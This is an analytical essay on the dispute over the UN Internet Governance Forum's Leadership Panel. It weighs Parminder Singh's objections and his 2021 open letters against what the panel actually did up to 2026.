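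With a body of this kind, the ride-hailing companies could still argue at the IGF and in an advisory group against sharing their data, but governments would choose the threshold and be accountable for it. The companies could also lobby national delegations, and a delegation from a large company's home country may need little persuading. However, a government that disagreed would have a seat from which to object.

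In November 2021, participants on internet policy mailing lists were discussing Singh's campaign against the IGF Leadership Panel, a later product of the UN's follow-up, and asked what alternative he had to offer. In his email *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* (2021), Singh called the question a distraction from the decision at hand and said he had given full alternatives on these lists almost every six months for years. His statements since 2012, including his 2013 answers to the UN questionnaire, support this. It is harder to see how he would get governments to agree to his alternative, since two UN working groups had already failed to agree on any new mechanism. A defender of IGF Plus can fairly argue that an existing forum, even an imperfect one, is more useful than a better body that may never be created.

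A more serious objection is that a UN body would empower states that censor. Ray listed Sudan, India, Ethiopia, China and Venezuela among the countries where the state had shut down the internet, restricted access or removed content in the first half of 2019. India, one of these countries, had proposed the UN committee. Singh could reply that these governments already censor without the UN's help, and that a UN body would give them no new power at home. But it could make their censorship more respectable if a majority of states agreed on norms that treated it as ordinary regulation.

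His comparison with the OECD is weakest here. The OECD's members are mostly democracies, so rich countries can accept its procedure among themselves and still refuse it in a body where censoring governments have an equal vote. A UN body could start from the Tunis text, in which governments reaffirmed the freedom to "seek, receive, impart and use information", but some governments that accepted it have since cut off their citizens' internet access. More recently, Singh's allies in the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, have taken up the problem. They want the UN's human rights office to monitor internet shutdowns routinely, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for structural reforms*. Monitoring would make censorship harder to hide, but it would not stop a censoring government from voting on the rules.

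## From the report to the IGF Leadership Panel

Guterres did not choose any of the panel's three models. In his May 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation (United Nations, 2020), he noted that they were still being discussed and listed seven ideas for improving the Internet Governance Forum. The first, in paragraph 93(a), was a "strategic and empowered" body of senior people from every stakeholder group. This High Level Multistakeholder Body would address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to the forum's discussions, and pass policy proposals and recommendations to decision-making bodies. Another idea was a fundraising strategy. Guterres supported all seven ideas and intended to carry them out "as appropriate".

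Germany and the United Arab Emirates ran the consultations on the three models and set out the results in *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020). In their July draft, they reported wide support for a small leadership group, "similar to an executive committee", that would include business leaders and work alongside the forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group. They found more support for developing the forum's existing working groups than for creating the policy incubator. But they also reported wide support for the forum to "propose soft law or norm-building instruments". Singh's allies soon warned Guterres about this kind of soft law.

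### The open letter of March 2021

On 5 March 2021 Singh circulated the Just Net Coalition's open letter to Guterres with a covering message, *Big Tech governing Big Tech* (2021). The letter had sixteen initial signatories. Singh gave other groups until 7 March to endorse it, and more than 150 eventually did. The coalition published the final version in several languages, including German, under the title *Mehr als 170 Zivilgesellschaftliche Gruppen widersetzen sich Plänen* ("More than 170 civil society groups oppose plans").

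The signatories include Friends of the Earth International, the People's Health Movement and the European branch of the farmers' movement La Via Campesina, none of which works mainly on internet issues. Their support fits the letter's claim that companies were also gaining a role in health and food policy, but it is weaker evidence of what regular IGF participants wanted.

The English text on Brave New Europe has three demands:

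1. The UN should shelve the High Level Multistakeholder Body.
2. It should separate practical help with digital technology from the making of digital policy, and limit "digital cooperation" to practical help and policy dialogue.
3. It should start a new formal consultation, under the WSIS guidelines, on a democratic system of global digital governance.

The signatories worried about the timing because calls to regulate the largest technology companies were growing in the United States, the EU and developing countries. The signatories expected the new body to help those companies resist regulation. They called it "a Big Tech led body for Global Governance of Big Tech" and predicted that it would end democratic, multilateral governance.

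In the second annex they also asked how the body could relay recommendations from the IGF when the forum had no means of making any. They concluded that the body would have to shape the recommendations itself. The argument is good because the forum had a mandate to make recommendations but no settled way of making them, so whoever filled that gap would have real influence.

In the same annex, however, the signatories mistakenly quoted the panel's description of the policy incubator, a different unit, to show that the body would make policy. The soft-law proposal in the options paper would have been better evidence.

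### Would money buy a seat?

The signatories' most serious charge was that the "main proposal currently on the table" suggested linking a seat on the body to funding. The options paper doesn't support this. Germany and the UAE did ask for money, especially from the private sector, and thought contributions should reflect what each donor could afford. But neither their summary nor their proposal for a leadership group makes a seat depend on a contribution.

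The signatories were relying on a different text, *Some ideas on how to operationalize the MHLB* (2020), by a working group of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group. The working group thought that some senior people on the body would probably have a bigger incentive to consider funding the IGF's secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all". The signatories quoted the whole sentence in their annex and saw more than a hint of "pay to play" in it. But their letter described money as a way to get a seat, whereas the working group expected people who already had seats to become more willing to give. Singh was more careful in his covering message, writing only of "strong hints".

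A weaker version of the charge is easier to defend. A forum that depends on donations has a reason to please its donors, and whoever selects members may notice which candidates could bring in money, even without a rule about paying for seats.

The terms of reference that the UN later adopted rule out any link between membership and financial contributions, but they also ask members to look for new funding. The IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) includes these terms and reports more than $500,000 from private sources in 2025, about a sixth of the $3 million a year the members thought the secretariat needed. It does not name the donor, so readers cannot check whether the donor had ties to any member. The members also wanted money from the regular UN budget, which would reduce the forum's dependence on companies.

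### APC's conditions

APC (2021) and fifteen other organisations, including Access Now and the Internet Society, took a milder position in a joint letter to the office of the UN technology envoy on 23 March. They asked for a strict comparison of costs and benefits first, rather than for the UN to drop the idea, because they said the IGF's main problem had been a lack of resources and commitment. They wrote that any new body should belong to the IGF, work as a peer of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, and take no decisions for the forum's community.

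Like Singh's allies, they held that the Tunis Agenda should set the limits of the forum's mandate, and they mentioned the growing power of large technology companies. But they thought a properly designed body could help the forum, while the March signatories saw no role for one.

The division continued when the UN invited nominations. APC put candidates forward, although it worried that "a few powerful private and political forces" might dominate, and it made its participation conditional on a chance to establish a democratic process. APC thought it could reduce the danger from inside, whereas Singh thought that taking part would make the new body legitimate.

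### Singh and Mueller

By November 2021 the proposed body had become the IGF Leadership Panel, with ten members. Nominations were open until 29 November, according to the secretariat's call, *IGF LEADERSHIP PANEL* (2021). On 24 November Singh sent a second letter to Guterres, asking him to withdraw the decision and urging other groups, especially in civil society and the technical community, not to nominate anyone.

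This was also a joint text, signed by Singh for IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition and by Milton Mueller for the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech. The project published it as *The IGF needs diverse participants, not leaders* and described the two sides as having "widely divergent political perspectives". In its introduction, the project complained of growing "governmental domination" of the IGF. Singh did want governments to make global digital policy, but not at the IGF.

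They could agree because the letter dealt only with the forum's purpose. They held that the forum exists to let many people discuss policy as equals and should have no policy positions of its own. In their view, a group of leaders would divide participants by status and might promote its own choices over the community's. People would then compete to have their views presented as the "IGF position", and those who lost would gradually stop taking part. The two men also feared that the Leadership Panel would take over work from the Multistakeholder Advisory Group little by little.

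This letter does not mention large technology companies, private funding or enhanced cooperation, which were the main subjects of the March letter. Mueller's signature made it harder to dismiss the opposition as a campaign for more government control. In return, Singh gave up the chance to tell Guterres in the same letter what the UN should build instead.

In a message of his own on 27 November, Singh also claimed wide support, writing that an overwhelming number of responses to the UN's consultation had opposed such a structure and quoting the Internet Society as "not convinced" of the need for one. He added that some civil society groups had tried to run a nomination process, which his own group boycotted, and that it had collapsed for lack of interest. But opinion was more mixed. At a consultation held by EuroDIG, the European regional forum on internet governance, participants broadly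 agreed with the reasons for creating the body, though they did not want it to weaken the IGF's bottom-up character.

### The "post office"

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had served on the UN working group that proposed the IGF, answered the letter the same day. He wrote that more than a dozen global bodies were now negotiating on cybersecurity, the digital economy and related issues, and that their diplomats often had no idea what people had discussed at the IGF. He expected the Leadership Panel to close this gap. Its members would work like a "post office", carrying messages between the forum and governments, and would not be new policy-makers. He thought a boycott would only weaken civil society.

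Singh replied that the UN was looking for the wrong people for this job. It wanted ministers and chief executives, whom he called "big-ego people" fond of their own views. He imagined a Leadership Panel with ministers from France and Indonesia, a senior vice-president of Microsoft, the head of the Indian software company TCS, and the heads of two internet organisations. He could not see a minister or chief executive setting aside strong views on data to present an IGF working group's paper at an important meeting. If the task was only to hand over or summarise the paper, he said, officials would do it better and would know "where to stop". He suggested adding two or three people to the secretariat or to the UN department that supports the forum.

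The reply exposes a weakness in Kleinwächter's account, since he had also called the members "ambassadors", and ambassadors are supposed to argue. But Singh left out a reason to choose prominent people, which is that a minister may take a call from another minister and ignore a paper from the secretariat. Officials would probably convey messages more faithfully, but they may find it harder to get attention.

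Evan Leibovitch, a Canadian who followed internet governance from some distance, defended the Secretary-General on nearly opposite grounds. In his message of 25 November, he wrote that the IGF's one job was to find workable ideas for governing the internet that neither industry nor states had captured, and that it had preferred talk to action. He was unsure whether the Leadership Panel was worse than the problem it was meant to solve. But he thought Guterres could easily ignore a letter that offered no other reform.

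Singh agreed that the IGF had become an insiders' bubble. He compared Leibovitch's position to giving up on liberal democracy and calling for a good dictator. He also asked how anyone could agree with both defenders, when Kleinwächter thought the forum was a success that needed better connections and Leibovitch thought it had failed. This is a fair question for people who endorsed both, but it doesn't refute either argument, since someone can support a new body for Kleinwächter's reasons while rejecting Leibovitch's.

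### The appointments of August 2022

Guterres went ahead with the Leadership Panel and appointed ten members in August 2022. Global Issues' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022) lists them along with five ex officio seats, including one for his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Vint Cerf became chair. Cerf and Gill had both worked on the 2018 High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation.

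Singh had been right about the members' rank, as they included a former president of Estonia, the top official of India's technology ministry and several chief executives. He was less accurate about the companies. The IGF's membership page lists Hatem Dowidar, who runs the Emirati telecommunications group e&, and Maria Fernanda Garza, a Mexican chief executive and chair of the International Chamber of Commerce's board, in the private-sector seats. Neither came from the American companies Singh most often criticised.

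Cerf is harder to classify. The IGF describes him as a designer of the internet's basic protocols and a founder of the Internet Society, without mentioning Google, where he worked. Each group had two seats, so he presumably filled one of the technical community's. Counting him as business would give companies three of the ten members, including the chair, which is a strong presence but not domination.

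People from civil society joined the panel despite the boycott. 'Gbenga Sesan, whose organisation Paradigm Initiative had signed APC's letter in March 2021, became a member, as did Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

The body's role had also shrunk. In the Roadmap, it was to coordinate follow-up and relay policy recommendations. Under the terms of reference, the Leadership Panel advises on the IGF, promotes it, helps raise money, and exchanges its outputs with other forums. The terms still call the panel "empowered" but give it no authority to decide policy. Singh's allies may have helped narrow the role, though the working group had already written in September 2020 that the body should take no decisions for the IGF.

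### What the Leadership Panel did with its position

In its 2025 report, the IGF Leadership Panel counts nine contributions to the Global Digital Compact, the framework for digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in 2024. Cerf made three, Ressa made one, and three were joint letters with the Multistakeholder Advisory Group. The Leadership Panel made five more contributions to the twenty-year review of WSIS, some with members of the advisory group. The joint work is some evidence against the fear that one group would sideline the other.

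Most of this was lobbying for the IGF. The members asked governments to recognise it as the main multistakeholder platform, to renew its mandate, and not to create parallel UN processes. Neither Singh nor Kleinwächter had predicted quite this. The members did more than deliver messages, but they argued for the forum rather than for their own companies or ministries.

Singh's prediction is better supported by *The Internet We Want*, the framework the Leadership Panel completed in 2024. The panel's members presented it as a synthesis of the IGF's messages and had invited comments at the 2023 forum in Kyoto. But they also wrote what the Leadership Panel "believes" and took positions on disputed policy. They wanted "light-touch" regulation for internet connectivity and warned that rules on keeping data within national borders could restrict innovation and lead to inefficient investment. Singh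 had used data as his example in 2021 to show why leaders would not simply pass on a paper.

The members also called for strong privacy protection, end-to-end encryption, affordable access and an end to internet shutdowns, and they wanted companies to respect human rights, so the framework was not a list of corporate demands. Nothing in the report shows that Dowidar, Garza or Cerf used it to help an employer. The evidence supports Singh's claim that senior people would take positions of their own, but not the March signatories' claim that large technology companies would control them.

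The Leadership Panel also proposed that the IGF use the framework to review and report its progress. This comes close to what Singh and Mueller had feared, because a document by a small appointed group would help define what counts as progress for everyone at the forum.

In October 2023 Cerf and Gill went further in a joint newspaper article. They asked whether UN agencies should control the internet or governments should leave it to the private sector, and called the question "in many ways" moot because the multistakeholder approach had worked. For Singh, the role of governments was the question that the Tunis summit had left unfinished. Cerf and Gill were entitled to their view, but as the Leadership Panel's chair and the UN's technology envoy, they were making a political argument, not just passing on messages.

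There is less evidence that the messages got through. The members judged that their greatest success was as a bridge between the IGF and decision-makers, and they list appearances at events from Davos to the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. They do not identify a treaty, law or negotiating text that changed because of something said at the forum. In their March 2025 paper on the IGF's future, they acknowledged "limited clarity" about how its discussions influence policy, and nobody could show that Kleinwächter's gap had closed.

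The signatories' gravest prediction in March 2021, that the new body would rise to the top of global digital governance, has not come true either. Instead, member states adopted the Compact, and the Leadership Panel was one of the groups that tried to influence them. The panel could still become more powerful, but in its first three years it asked governments for things more often than it told them what to do.

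### The forum becomes permanent

In December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF permanent through resolution 80/173, the outcome of the twenty-year WSIS review. The Leadership Panel had asked for this, though governments may well have done it anyway. Singh opposed the Leadership Panel but never opposed a lasting forum. In his letter with Mueller, he had defended the IGF as a standing place for public participation in digital policy.

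Enhanced cooperation has no comparable institution. During the review, the two diplomats leading the negotiations invited members of the Leadership Panel and the Multistakeholder Advisory Group to form an informal sounding board, which discussed enhanced cooperation and digital sovereignty, among other subjects. The March 2021 signatories had feared that the new body would replace enhanced cooperation, and four years later some of its members were advising diplomats on the subject. They had no vote, but they had more access than the critics.

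The forum is now permanent, but it is still unsettled who will fund it. According to a 2026 paper published on CircleID, which grew out of a webinar by the advisory group's strategy working group, the forum still needs "stable, predictable funding" and broader participation. Until it has that funding, large private donations will keep raising the concern behind the March letter, even if no donor receives a seat.

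Governments will next return to these issues in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact. Schoemaker (2026) explains in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that they could examine only the Compact's own commitments or look at the whole range of digital arrangements that now exist outside the UN. Many of those arrangements choose their own members, which leaves weaker countries with little say. Singh made much the same complaint about the OECD in 2012.

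Schoemaker wants the wider review. He does not want a new institution to bridge the existing ones, and thinks nobody is asking for one. Singh did not propose his UN agency for that purpose. As of September 2026, the review's scope was still undecided, and the Compact leaves the process to co-facilitators appointed by the President of the General Assembly.
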